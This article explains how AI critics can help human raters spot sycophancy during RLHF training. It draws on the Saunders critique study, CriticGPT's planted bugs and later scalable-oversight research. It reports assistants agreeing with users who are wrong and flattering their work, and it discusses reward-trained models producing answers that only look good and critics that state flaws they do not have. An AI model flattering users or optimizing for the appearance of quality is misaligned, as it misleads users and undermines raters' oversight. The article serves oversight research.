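# AI-written critiques as aids for human raters judging whether an assistant agrees too readily

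## How raters train an assistant, and where a critique comes in

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgement. They pay raters to read pairs of answers and pick the better one, then adjust the assistant to give more answers of the sort that raters pick. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with a mistaken user to one that corrects the mistake, and an assistant trained on such choices can learn to agree too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

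One proposed remedy is to have a second AI model, the critic, help the rater. The critic reads the question and the answer and writes out what is wrong with the answer, including any point the assistant conceded to the user without good reason. A rating that the rater gives after reading the critique is an assisted rating. Whether assisted ratings would reduce sycophancy depends on how raters' choices affect training and on distinguishing bad agreement from good, which is harder than it sounds.

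### A wrong claim, a right claim and a poem

Suppose a user gives an assistant a short Python function that takes two collections and returns the items in the first that are also in the second.

```python
def shared(xs, ys):
    known = list(ys)
    found = []
    for x in xs:
        if x in known:
            found.append(x)
    return found
```

The user says that the function runs in linear time because it has one loop. (Linear time means that the work grows in proportion to the input, so doubling the data doubles the wait.) The assistant replies that yes, the function runs in linear time.

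It doesn't. The variable `known` holds a list, and Python searches a list by checking each entry in order until it finds a match or reaches the end. So `if x in known` runs a second loop, even though the word "for" appears only once. With 10,000 items in each collection and none in common, the function makes 100 million comparisons, and doubling both collections quadruples the work. I'll call this version A.

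Version B differs by one word. Its second line reads `known = set(ys)`. A set keeps its items in a hash table, which works out from the item itself where to look, so a lookup takes about the same time on average however many items the set holds. The same data now need one pass to build the set and then some 10,000 lookups. The user makes the same remark, the assistant gives the same reply, and this time the user is right, on average. (A pedant could add that an unlucky collection of items brings the slow search back, and that counting visible loops is a poor way to reach the conclusion. The conclusion still holds.)

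The reply to version A is sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's claim, choice or work when the case calls for correction or qualification. The reply to version B is warranted agreement, which means agreeing with a user who is right, or acknowledging a real preference or experience. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta. They first label the user's claim as valid, invalid, unsupported, contested and so on, then assess the assistant's response. They count agreement against the assistant only if the claim warranted a challenge. They treat strongly challenging a valid claim as a separate error, called inappropriate pushback. Their label "partially valid" covers a true claim that leaves out an important qualification, and a strict grader might apply it to version B because the user forgot to say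 "on average".

Other researchers define sycophancy differently. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, a much-cited paper from Anthropic, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) use the word for a model that seeks human approval "in unwanted ways", and concentrate on answers that match the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) describes that emphasis on belief over truth as the popular definition. Researchers have not settled on the term itself, though. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) mentions one pair who replaced "sycophancy" with "agreeableness bias" between two drafts of the same paper.

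A third user pastes in a poem, says "I wrote this", and asks how good it is. The assistant calls it a masterpiece. A definition of sycophancy based on truth is hard to apply here, because there is no answer key for a poem's quality. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) instead defines sycophancy as letting affirmation of the user displace independent judgement, which doesn't require a factual error. Praise without grounds can be a sign of this, but warmth, politeness and sincere agreement on their own are not.

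Sharma and colleagues measured the problem without having to judge how good any poem was. They asked assistants to comment on a poem, then asked again with a remark added, such as that the user really liked the poem or had written it. The poem stayed the same, so any change in the verdict had to come from the remark or from chance, which is why the test needs many poems. The comments were more favourable when the user claimed to like the poem or to have written it, and less favourable when the user claimed to dislike it. The same happened with arguments and solutions to maths problems. This shows that an assistant flatters in general, but it gives little help to a rater who has to decide whether a single glowing reply to a single poem is too favourable.

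### From answers to labels to a trained assistant

Before raters are involved, developers take a language model that can only continue a text and fine-tune it on examples of questions with good answers until it replies to questions as an assistant would. Lambert (2025) explains this step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method.

Next, the developers give the model a prompt and sample two or more replies. The replies differ because the model picks its words partly at random. For version A, one reply might be "yes, linear" and another might point out the search through the list.

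A rater then compares the two answers. Many interfaces offer a scale, such as five points running from "the first is much better" to "the second is much better", with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Before training, developers commonly discard the strength of the preference and keep only a preference label, which records which answer the rater chose. The label doesn't include the rater's reasons or show that the chosen answer is correct. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer only has to be better than the alternative on the screen, and both may be wrong. He puts the price of a single human label in 2026 at around a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, so every extra minute a rater spends reading costs money.

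The labels go into a reward model, a second language model that developers train to predict how highly raters would score an answer. (Some papers call it a preference model.) It reads a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The usual recipe, which borrows a statistical model of paired comparisons named after Bradley and Terry, turns two such numbers into a probability:

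P(rater chooses *y*₁ over *y*₂) = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Only the gap between the scores matters. If the reward model scores the correcting answer one point above the agreeing answer, it predicts that a rater will choose the correction about 73% of the time. Training then compares this prediction with the rater's label, using the penalty −log σ(*r*(chosen) − *r*(rejected)). The penalty is about 0.31 if the rater chose the correction and about 1.31 if the rater chose the agreeing answer. A large penalty raises the score of the answer the rater chose and lowers the score of the other.

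A single label has little effect, but over many thousands the reward model comes to rely on whatever features of an answer best predict the raters' choices. If raters tend to choose "yes, linear" in cases like version A, agreement with the user becomes one of those features, and the reward model will score it higher even on prompts no rater has seen. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe a less obvious way this can happen. When most users in a dataset are right, raters have good reason to favor answers that agree with them, but the reward model may still learn a general link between agreeing and scoring well. Labels on version B alone can't teach it the difference between a list and a set. It also needs examples like version A with the right answer chosen.

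Last, the developers train the assistant itself. The assistant answers a large batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the assistant's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No rater reads these answers, and the reward model only approximates the raters' judgments. Developers therefore usually add a penalty (the "KL penalty") for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model. Without it, the assistant may learn to produce badly written text that still scores well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, adds that companies usually repeat this sequence, collecting more preference data and updating the reward model as they go.

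A popular variation, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the labelled pairs. Developers also get some of their labels from AI models, which cost less than a cent per judgement. Sharma and colleagues report that, for Claude 2, people judged which answers were helpful and an AI judged which were harmless. Wherever people supply the labels, errors in their choices can be trained into the assistant.

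### The rater is usually someone else

The rater is usually not the end user, the person who asked the question and whose views the answer may flatter. End users do sometimes rate answers themselves and choose the flattering one. Many products ask their users for a thumbs up or down, and on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, users vote on the replies to their own prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe an in-between arrangement in an early Anthropic dataset, for which crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer as though the request had been their own.

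Whether raters judge answers to their own prompts matters for sycophancy because a rater with no stake in a claim has less reason to enjoy hearing it confirmed. When Sharma and colleagues had crowdworkers compare answers to users with mistaken beliefs, they deliberately used people other than the believer, expecting this to make the feedback more reliable. Lambert lists whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers as an open question in the field, and credits the idea to the researcher John Schulman. Separating the two roles is impractical in a long conversation, which has to continue in real time and can't if somebody else must first choose between the replies.

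An outside rater also knows less than the user. The rater of version A did not write the function and may not program in Python, and the rater of the poem can't tell whether its author wanted edits or encouragement before a wedding. A rater may choose the agreeable response because they missed an error or because they prefer agreement, and the preference label is the same in both cases.

### What the critic gets and what it writes

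*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), an early OpenAI study, describes the critic's task in its simplest form, in which a model takes a question and an answer and writes a criticism in ordinary prose. In one example, the task is to summarize the setting of a story about a quiet king who does all the work himself. The answer describes a medieval kingdom, but the end of the story names the king as "Minecraft Steve". The critique reads, "The answer should mention that the setting is a video game." This helps a rater who skimmed the last line see what to check.

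For version A, a good critique might run like this:

> The running time is wrong. `known` is a list, so `x in known` checks its entries one by one for every item of `xs`. For two collections of length n, that can mean n² comparisons. The assistant should have corrected the user and suggested a set.

It names the line and gives a reason that the rater can check, and it mentions the concession to the user only after showing that there was something to correct. Now take a critique of version B:

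> The assistant agrees too quickly. `x in known` is a hidden second loop that checks the entries of `known` one by one for every item of `xs`, so the function takes quadratic time. The assistant should have corrected the user.

This is a false criticism, a comment that names a problem the answer does not have. It is as fluent as the good one, and a rater who doesn't know how sets work can't tell the two apart. If the rater acts on the false one, they will mark the assistant down for agreeing with a user who was right.

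A critic can make false criticisms because of how developers set it up, as well as because of its ignorance. Saunders and colleagues forced their model to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect. To deal with this, they used one score to estimate whether an answer had any flaw worth asking about and another to estimate whether a critique was valid and helpful. A developer who used neither score would be making the critic find fault with version B even if it had no flaws.

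The critic can also help with the poem, though less. If the assistant praised the flawless rhymes and the second verse doesn't rhyme, the critic can point this out and the rater can check. It can also note that the praise mentions no particular line and would fit any poem. But if the critic says only that the praise is too generous, it is giving a second opinion, which the rater can check no better than the assistant's opinion of the poem.

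### Before, beside or after

The critic's text can reach the rater at different moments, and the choice probably matters a good deal.

A developer can show the critique before the rater reads the answer. The rater of version A then goes straight to the line with the hidden search, which saves time and makes the error hard to miss. But the rater never forms an independent view. A rater who has just read the false criticism of version B will look for a second loop and may well believe they have found one.

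When the critique appears beside the answer, raters can read the two in any order and move back and forth between them. This layout is easy to build, but some raters will read the answer carefully while others read only the critique, and the developer won't know who did which.

Alternatively, the rater can choose alone first, then see the critique and confirm or change the choice. This takes longer, and raters may resist changing a choice they have already made. But it produces two labels for every comparison, so the developer can count how often raters changed a wrong choice to a right one after seeing the critique, and how often they did the reverse.

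Because the rater compares two answers, a fair set-up needs a critique of each. A critic that comments only on the agreeing answer biases the comparison before the rater has weighed anything. In the standard process, the reward model's training data includes the prompt, the answers and the rater's label, but not the critique, so the critic can influence the assistant only by changing what the rater chooses. Anthropic's Constitutional AI works differently. As Lambert describes it, a model criticises and rewrites answers according to a list of written principles, and an AI also picks the preferred answer.

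### The remedy and its doubters

Sharma and colleagues listed help for raters among several possible remedies for sycophancy, along with pooling the judgements of more people and training on synthetic data. They cited Saunders and colleagues for the idea and did not test it. The idea also fits Google DeepMind's broader safety plans. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) expect human overseers to fall behind as systems grow more capable, and plan to use AI to help oversee AI.

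Supporters of critiques cite experiments in which people found more flaws in summaries and code with a critic's help than without it. Doubters mainly object that raters may defer to the critic even when its criticisms are false. They also worry that the critic, which may have learned its habits from the same kind of human ratings, may be too lenient with an answer because it endorses the user's existing view. Part of the disagreement is about why raters reward agreement. A critique can help a rater who missed a flaw, but it may not sway one who noticed the flaw and still preferred the friendlier answer.

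## The case for critiques: raters find more flaws in summaries

A critique can help a rater catch a flaw they would otherwise miss. To find the hidden search in version A without help, a rater has to suspect the running time and then go through the function line by line, knowing how long each operation takes. A rater who has read a good critique only has to check whether `x in known` searches a list entry by entry. They can look that up, or run the function on 10,000 items and then on 20,000 and see whether the running time doubles or quadruples.

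Supporters think that for most work, "evaluation is easier than generation", as Jan Leike, one of the OpenAI researchers behind the Saunders study, puts it in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He points out that football fans can tell who is winning without being able to play. A paper for NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, yet committees agree on whether to accept it 77% of the time. He grants that signing your name is easier than telling whether a squiggle is your signature, and that an answer built to deceive may be much harder to judge than an honest one. He also leaves open whether reviewing code is easier than writing it when the reviewer can't run it.

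Judging a long answer can still be too hard for one person, so the proposal splits the job in two. Saunders and colleagues explain the split with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Write *V*(*q*, *a*, *c*) = 1 if the rater, given question *q*, answer *a* and critique *c*, judges the critique valid, and 0 if not. Then:

*a* is a good answer if *V*(*q*, *a*, *c*) = 0 for every possible critique *c*

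An unaided rater has to search through the possible critiques and judge them. With a critic, the rater only has to work out *V* for the few critiques shown. One valid critique of a serious flaw is enough to reject the reply to version A.

Critiques help only if the critic can find the assistant's mistakes. If it can't, the rater sees no valid critique and passes the answer, and training then rewards answers that merely look good. Supporters expect a critic as capable as the assistant to find mistakes, because pointing out one is easier than avoiding all of them. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to answer and to critique, so the critic could use whatever the model had learned about its own mistakes.

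Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the premise on people. They gave 32 graduates, most of them full-time data annotators, 64-question multiple-choice tests and rotated them through three jobs. In the first, people answered a question directly. In the second, they read two other people's worked answers and decided what was right. In the third, they also read two critiques of those answers. On high-school maths, accuracy rose from 66% to 83% to 91%, and each question took about 15 minutes in each job. Checking was easier than answering, but by less than these figures suggest, because part of the rise comes from having more people's work to go on. When the researchers pooled several direct answers by majority vote, to match the total effort behind the third job, direct answering reached 82%. On an English reading test,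 a vote among people doing the second job did about as well as one person doing the third (both around 61%).

### Eight critiques beside a summary

Saunders and colleagues ran the founding experiment on summaries. OpenAI paid contractors by the hour to read a question about a text and a summary meant to answer it, then list as many different faults in the summary as they could find. The texts were stories, news and encyclopedia articles, longer than those in the critic's training data. Judging a summary wasn't especially hard. It took about ten minutes, according to OpenAI's announcement of the study, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022).

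The model that wrote the critiques also wrote some of the summaries. People wrote honest summaries, and the same people wrote deliberately misleading ones, each with a flaw meant to be serious but slow to spot. Raters judged all three kinds with and without critiques, for six conditions in total, and no rater had seen the text before. Assisted raters saw up to eight critiques beside the summary, sorted by the model's estimate of how helpful each one was. They could copy a critique into their list and edit it.

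A former colleague of the team gives an example in a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, also called *ai written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The question was what happened to a character named Yafa in the winter of 1990. In the misleading summary, soldiers came to take her mother, and the critique pointed out that they took her father. An unassisted rater also found this error.

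Across the three kinds of summary, assisted raters found about 50% more faults in roughly the same time.

| Measure | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which raters found a fault | 54% | 78% |
| Mean rating of model-written summaries, from 1 to 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted errors found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid criticisms per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
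| Share of those raters' criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted errors are the best evidence, because the person who wrote each misleading summary also wrote down its flaw and later checked whether the raters had found it. A longer list of faults is weaker evidence, since it might only show that raters copied the critic, and they edited just 15% of the critiques they adopted. The raters' gain on planted errors was 18 percentage points. Each of the two rates being compared has a standard error of 5 points, so the gain is about two and a half times its own standard error. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 32 points. Even with eight critiques on the screen, raters missed more than half of the planted errors.

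The same writers judged whether the other criticisms were valid. The valid share hardly changed, which suggests that the raters didn't become much less selective. But the raters wrote more criticisms in total, so the number of invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per misleading summary, calculated from the table.

In an earlier trial, raters found more flaws when they had more critiques. They found 0.74 flaws per summary on their own, 1.06 with four critiques and 1.31 with eight. They were possibly a little quicker with four critiques than with none.

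It is unclear how much of this would carry over to sycophancy. Most of the extra faults were minor, and the largest group were omissions. Raters also found more inaccuracies, the category that "yes, linear" would fall into, but that increase was modest. The questions gave no sign of what the reader hoped to hear, so the summaries could not be slanted to please them. The drop in ratings doesn't by itself show better judgement, since a person who has just read eight criticisms may rate any summary lower.

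The critic had also learned by imitating critiques from the same pool of raters, so the researchers thought it unlikely to write anything that no rater could have written. It probably helped mainly by pointing out flaws the raters could have found themselves. Leike similarly wonders whether the raters just "aren't actually that careful". Such a critic would help a Python programmer who skimmed version A, but it might not help someone who has never heard of a hash table.

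### Choosing between two answers

Reward models learn from comparisons, and the 2022 evidence that critiques help raters make comparisons is much weaker. Saunders and colleagues started with comparisons but switched to fault-finding when comparisons proved hard to work with. In an experiment reported in an appendix, they used the pooled choices of five unassisted raters as an answer key and tested whether critiques brought a single rater closer to it. Critiques written by people did so by a statistically significant margin, while the gains from model-written critiques were small and within the noise.

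That limits the case for critiques, because a preference label records only which answer the rater preferred. Suppose a rater compares the agreeing reply to version A with one that corrects the user. The critic points out that the first gets the running time wrong and that the second doesn't mention that set lookups are fast only on average. Both criticisms are valid, so a rater who just counts faults would judge the replies equal. To choose well, the rater has to see that the first fault ruins the answer and the second is minor. Most of the extra faults found in the summary experiment were minor and would seldom decide a comparison. A critique also can't improve a choice that the rater would have got right without it.

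But the result is weak evidence that model critiques fail. According to the Alignment Forum post, the effects were small and a clear signal would have taken a huge amount of human time. Two raters in the study agreed on about 75% of comparisons. If critiques raised a rater's agreement with the answer key from 75% to 78%, a standard test would need about 3,200 comparisons with critiques and another 3,200 without to detect the change reliably. Five more raters would also have to judge every pair of answers to make the key.

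The answer key would be a problem in a study of sycophancy, because pooling five people's judgments reduces random errors but strengthens any bias they share. Suppose 70% of raters prefer the agreeing answer to some kind of question. A majority of five will then prefer it about 84% of the time, and an assisted rater who rightly chooses the answer that corrects the user will usually count as wrong. A fair test needs an answer key that doesn't come from unassisted raters' preferences.

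The success of the human-written critiques suggests that raters can use a good critique when they get one, so the model may not have been a good enough critic. In the same study, raters found the model's critiques helpful substantially less often than those written by people. Comparison is hard for models too. *CriticEval* (2024), a benchmark of models as critics, found that they did worse at comparing two answers than at commenting on one, because a comparison requires an accurate analysis of both.

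Wen and colleagues later ran a test close to the missing one, using questions with known answers. People read two answers from a model in Alibaba's Qwen family and decided what was right, either with or without the model's critiques of those answers. On hard maths questions, the critiques raised accuracy from 53% to 56% with the smaller of two models and from 69% to 70% with the larger. On an English test for language students, they raised accuracy with the smaller model from 59% to 67%. The percentages fit a test of 64 questions, in which case the smallest gain is a single question. Adding AI critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy slightly in all three cases.

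### Flaws a model can recognise but not state

A critic can also leave out a flaw it can detect. Saunders and colleagues compared how well their model detected flaws, measured by the probability it assigned to an answer being flawed, with how well it stated them in its critiques.

They took two answers to the same question and chose between them in three ways. The baseline was a random pick. To measure recognition, they picked the answer that the model thought less likely to be flawed. To measure statement, they had the model write a critique of each answer, asked a person whether each critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and picked the answer that came off better. If the recognition picks are better than the statement picks, the model's probabilities contain information that its critiques leave out. (With two answers there isn't much room for improvement. Even a perfect chooser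 beats a random pick only 75% of the time, counting a tie as half a win, because half the time the random pick is the same answer.)

On summaries, the models were better at recognizing flaws than at stating them, and the gap was about as wide for large models as for small ones. OpenAI concluded in its announcement that the models detect problems they "can't or don't articulate". Among the artificial tasks, the models were also better at recognizing flaws in a type of logic puzzle, but they were better at stating them in six-digit addition and on a reading test. Stating flaws has an advantage that may explain these exceptions, because somebody checks each critique against the truth, and a claim that one digit of a sum should be a 4 is easy to check.

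Some of the gap on summaries may not reflect hidden knowledge of errors. The researchers point out that the model might recognise a careless writer's style and predict that the summary is flawed without having found anything wrong with it. Later in 2022, Leike called the gap surprisingly small and wrote that the team had struggled to reproduce it cleanly, even on code they had prepared for the purpose. He was still worried that the gap didn't shrink as models grew.

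For sycophancy, the gap matters most when the concession is subtle. Suppose the assistant tells the user of version A, "For everyday purposes you can think of this as linear." Nobody would notice the difference on short lists, so the sentence is hard to call false, but it leaves the user with the wrong idea. The model may give this answer a high probability of being flawed and still write a critique that only asks for a code example. The rater sees a trivial complaint and accepts the concession. According to Saunders and colleagues, if a model can produce the better answer but can't explain what is wrong with the worse one, raters have no reason to mark the worse one down during training, and the assistant learns to give answers that only look good.

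Critiques can also do better than a model that learns to predict raters' verdicts. Saunders and colleagues give the example of an unknown security hole in code. The predictive model will learn to approve the code because raters approved it, but a critic might still describe the hole in a way that a rater can confirm. Similarly, a critic that mentions the list in version A can show the next rater a search that earlier raters overlooked.

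### A score in place of the rater

The same study includes a test in which no person checked the critiques. The researchers took pairs of summaries by the same writer, one honest and one misleading, and had the model pick out the honest one by two methods. The direct method used the model's probability that each summary was flawed. In the indirect method, the model wrote several critiques of each summary and estimated how helpful each critique was, and the summary whose critique got the highest estimate counted as the misleading one. The indirect method improved with more critiques but levelled off below the direct method.

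One likely reason is that a critique can be helpful without identifying a serious flaw. In a random sample from the paper, all five critiques of a summary of a politician's views on human rights are about the spelling of "principals". The model's scores separated good advice from bad, with the right correction, "principles", scoring 0.58 to 0.73 and two wrong ones (add an "l", add an "a") scoring less than 0.16. But a score of 0.73 for a spelling correction doesn't measure whether the summary misleads anybody, which a person would see at once.

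The researchers give another reason not to read too much into the critiques' loss to the direct method. The direct method learned from raters' verdicts, and if the raters' mistakes were mostly careless, they would average out over a large training set. The experiment didn't cover the case where raters share a bias, which would not average out. If raters tend to favour agreement, the direct method will learn to favour it too, and the critiques might do better.

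### What later models change

Saunders and colleagues used 2022 models in the style of GPT-3, trained to imitate people's critiques without reinforcement learning. One of their findings has since been reversed, at least for code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) report that people preferred a model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. If poor critiques caused the weak comparison result, a newer critic might do better.

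There is partial evidence that models check answers better than they produce them. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, asked OpenAI's GPT 5.4 about basketball games from around 2013. It gave the right score only half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. A critic like this could catch a user's mistake about a score it couldn't supply itself. However, these were yes-or-no verdicts, so they don't show that a model can explain the errors it recognises. The researchers also trained smaller models on an updated fact, and these models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one. A critic with this fault would approve of an assistant that agreed with a user's outdated claim.

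A small, cheap critic may have no such advantage. *Mind the Gap* (2024) measured how much models could improve their own answers by checking them. For the smallest models, almost no method of checking produced a gain. With some methods, the gain grew steadily with the computing power used in the model's initial training.

It is less clear whether critiques still help as much when the assistant improves. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to fault, but that their ability to criticise those answers improved faster. *Variation in Verification* (2025) is less encouraging. It found that a fixed checker improved the answers of weak to middling models most. That experiment had no human rater, and unlike Saunders and colleagues, it did not let the checker improve along with the answers. A company that upgrades its assistant but keeps last year's critic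 is closer to the fixed-checker experiment.

Newer critics can still be shallow. *DeepCritic* (2025) reports that models' critiques of maths solutions tend to be brief and often repeat the reasoning they are supposed to examine. On version A, such a critic would count one loop, as the user did, and report that the function is linear, so the rater would see the same mistake from the user, the assistant and the critic.

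In 2022 the raters were better at the task than the critic, so they were in a good position to overrule it. Raters may no longer have that advantage. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) studied help for raters on a task where an AI rater was already more accurate than a typical human rater. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), which proposes AI critiques as an aid in judging scientific papers, reports from a small trial that a detailed critique was wide-ranging but also influenced which issues the human supervisors focused on.

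## The case for critiques: critics trained on planted errors in code

The 2022 critic learned by imitating raters' critiques. A developer can instead have the model write many critiques, ask people to rank them, and train it to write more like the ones they rank highly. Assistants learn in the same way, and the method has the same weakness, because the people ranking the critiques may not be able to tell a sound one from a false one.

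McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI got around this by having people plant errors in code, so the person judging a critique knew at least one error it should identify. The team used this method to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family.

### How a contractor plants a bug

The questions and answers came from ChatGPT's training data, and every answer was at least half Python. The contractors came from the pool that worked on ChatGPT's training and reported a median of five years' Python experience.

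A contractor first edits a bug into an answer. In the paper's example, a user wants a function that makes a list of *n* empty lists. The original code creates each list separately. The contractor changes the line to `[[]] * n`, which looks like a neater equivalent but puts the same list in all *n* places, so an item added in one place appears in all of them. The contractor then describes the bug in writing, as if they had caught it while reviewing a colleague's code.

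Next, an existing critic reviews the altered code three times, and the contractor should keep the bug only if the critic misses it at least once. This filter is mild, since a critic that catches a bug 80% of the time will still miss it at least once in three tries about half the time (1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49). OpenAI didn't enforce the rule strictly, but the bugs still became noticeably subtler. The team also updated the checking critic twice, so an early version of CriticGPT checked many of the bugs.

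The same contractor then ranks four critiques of the altered code, three written by models and one made from the contractor's own description of the bug. On scales from 1 to 7, they record whether each critique names the planted bug, whether it misses any serious problem, and whether it contains a nitpick or a made-up problem. They also rate its overall quality. (Contractors tended to overrate their own critique, though they occasionally admitted that a model's was better.)

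The remaining steps are the same as those used to train an assistant, except that the reward model learns the overall rankings of critiques and the training adjusts the critic. The critic is given only the question and the answer, not the description of the bug.

Planting bugs seems to have mattered a great deal. Critics trained only on rankings of critiques of unaltered code did far worse, though GPT-4 rather than people judged them. Contractors disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for, and the team suspects that this gave the reward model poorer labels. But planting also led CriticGPT to leave out many kinds of error that contractors seldom planted.

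### More bugs found, more false criticism

One user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called `/safedir`. The answer checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would also pass, which is a real security flaw. The same critique also warned that opening the file only for reading could "create unintended vulnerabilities", which greatly overstates a small point.

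The two comments illustrate a pattern that ran through the project. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug and more likely to include a nitpick or a false criticism. To control the balance, McAleese and colleagues added a search that runs when the critic writes its critique. The program makes the critic begin by quoting a passage of the code, then samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, makes the critic quote another passage after each, and samples four continuations of both. Four rounds produce 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 candidates, and the program picks the one with the highest value of

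reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

The paper calls λ the length modifier. Suppose a critique of two passages scores 1.0 and a critique of four scores 0.7. With λ at 0.1, the totals are 1.2 and 1.1, so the shorter critique wins. With λ at 0.2, they are 1.4 and 1.5, so the longer one wins. A developer can therefore make the critic more thorough or more cautious without retraining it. In most of the experiments, the chosen critiques covered four passages on average.

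McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would give the best labels, because finding out would require collecting labels and training an assistant separately at each one, which they considered too expensive. For sycophancy, the best setting also depends on how often users are wrong. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of unwarranted agreement and wrongly objects to 10% of warranted agreement. If 100 of every 1,000 agreeing answers are unwarranted, it will make 80 sound objections and 90 false ones. If 500 are unwarranted, it will make 400 sound objections and 50 false ones. A setting that works well on conversations chosen because the user is mistaken could therefore do harm on ordinary traffic.

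### What CriticGPT caught

CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs in code than human contractors did, even though the contractors took a median of about 50 minutes per answer and could run the code. Contractors who didn't know who had written each critique also preferred CriticGPT's to human ones more than 80% of the time. McAleese and colleagues attribute the gap in bugs caught mainly to people writing shorter reviews, and then to unfamiliar software libraries and the difficulty of some bugs. But the test favours CriticGPT, because the bugs it was trained on came from the same procedure.

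The 63% figure comes from a fairer test, which used bugs that ChatGPT had made itself. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate is probably between about 58% and 67%. But an earlier rater had already caught each of these bugs, so the test leaves out the natural errors that raters miss, which are the ones they most need a critic to find.

The team also gave contractors CriticGPT's critique as a draft to edit. Contractors often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own. Judges preferred the edited critiques to those of unaided contractors 60% of the time. The edited critiques were much more thorough than unaided ones, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer false criticisms and nitpicks than CriticGPT's, but more than critiques people wrote alone. The contractors' main contribution was to remove bad comments, which they could do only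 if they recognised them.

The team also ran CriticGPT on a large set of ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with programming. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer with access to the critique. In 24% of these reviews, the person agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters lowered the ratings of "flawless" answers that much only 6% of the time.

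The 24% and 6% rates have different denominators, so they don't show that critiques quadruple the number of bad answers caught. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% covers "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT reported a problem in a quarter of the answers, 24% of that quarter would be 6% of the whole, and the advantage would disappear. A fair comparison would send the same flagged answers to a second group of raters without the critiques. The result shows that a critic trained mostly on Python bugs can find faults in other kinds of answer that people accept as serious, but it is unknown whether any of those faults was an unwarranted concession.

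In the experiment closest to ordinary preference labelling, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed. They had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running any code. Seeing a critique of each solution didn't help them significantly. The tests determined the right answer, so biased raters can't explain this result, as they might in the 2022 comparison experiment. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problems were too hard for the critic. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, while an early critic had one attempt, and no search, to find what was wrong. The mistake in version A is much easier to find, so a critic might well help there.

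The results were more encouraging on flaws that a model can recognise but not state. The team trained separate models to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, then looked at the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong. Critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of those cases, so on this task, asking for a critique brought out knowledge that asking for a verdict had not.

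### No trained assistant at the end

McAleese and colleagues didn't train an assistant on labels made with the critic's help. They write that the ideal evaluation would compare assistants trained with and without that help. Because of the cost, they instead assumed that catching more bugs leads to better labels and a better assistant. They also say this assumption could be wrong, because critics may remove some human biases but add new ones, and consistent biases in the labels could make training worse. For example, a critic that objects to every sentence beginning "You're right" makes the same mistake with every rater, so the mistake won't average out.

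They also caution that the code was short, that planted bugs differed from natural ones, and that the rate of false criticism was still high. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of the work, adds that the critic was built for errors found in a single place. Flattery is often not confined to one place. An assistant can get every fact about a poem right and still mislead its author by spending five sentences on the imagery and half a sentence on the metre.

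### Planting a concession

The method could carry over to agreement, although what follows is a proposal and not a report of an experiment. Start with an answer to version A that corrects the user:

> No, it takes quadratic time. `known` is a list, so `x in known` searches it entry by entry. Using `set(ys)` instead would make it linear on average.

A contractor edits in one concession:

> You're right, it's linear in practice. `known` is a list, so `x in known` takes a little longer on big inputs. You could use `set(ys)` if speed matters.

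The contractor then records that the assistant has confirmed a false claim and that "a little longer" is misleading, because doubling the data quadruples the work. As with CriticGPT, the contractor next checks that an existing critic sometimes misses the concession, then ranks critiques by whether they catch it. The procedure also produces a pair of answers, one known to be worse, which a researcher could use to test raters without relying on other raters' preferences.

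Contractors would need to agree on what a concession is. They could choose from the categories in *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy in long conversations, which include stating an excuse for the user as fact, inflating praise, and burying a sound conclusion where the user will overlook it. The grading instructions in *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) help clarify what counts as a concession. A polite "I understand why you might think that" doesn't count if the assistant goes on to correct the user, but "You are right" followed by an explanation of why the user is wrong often does.

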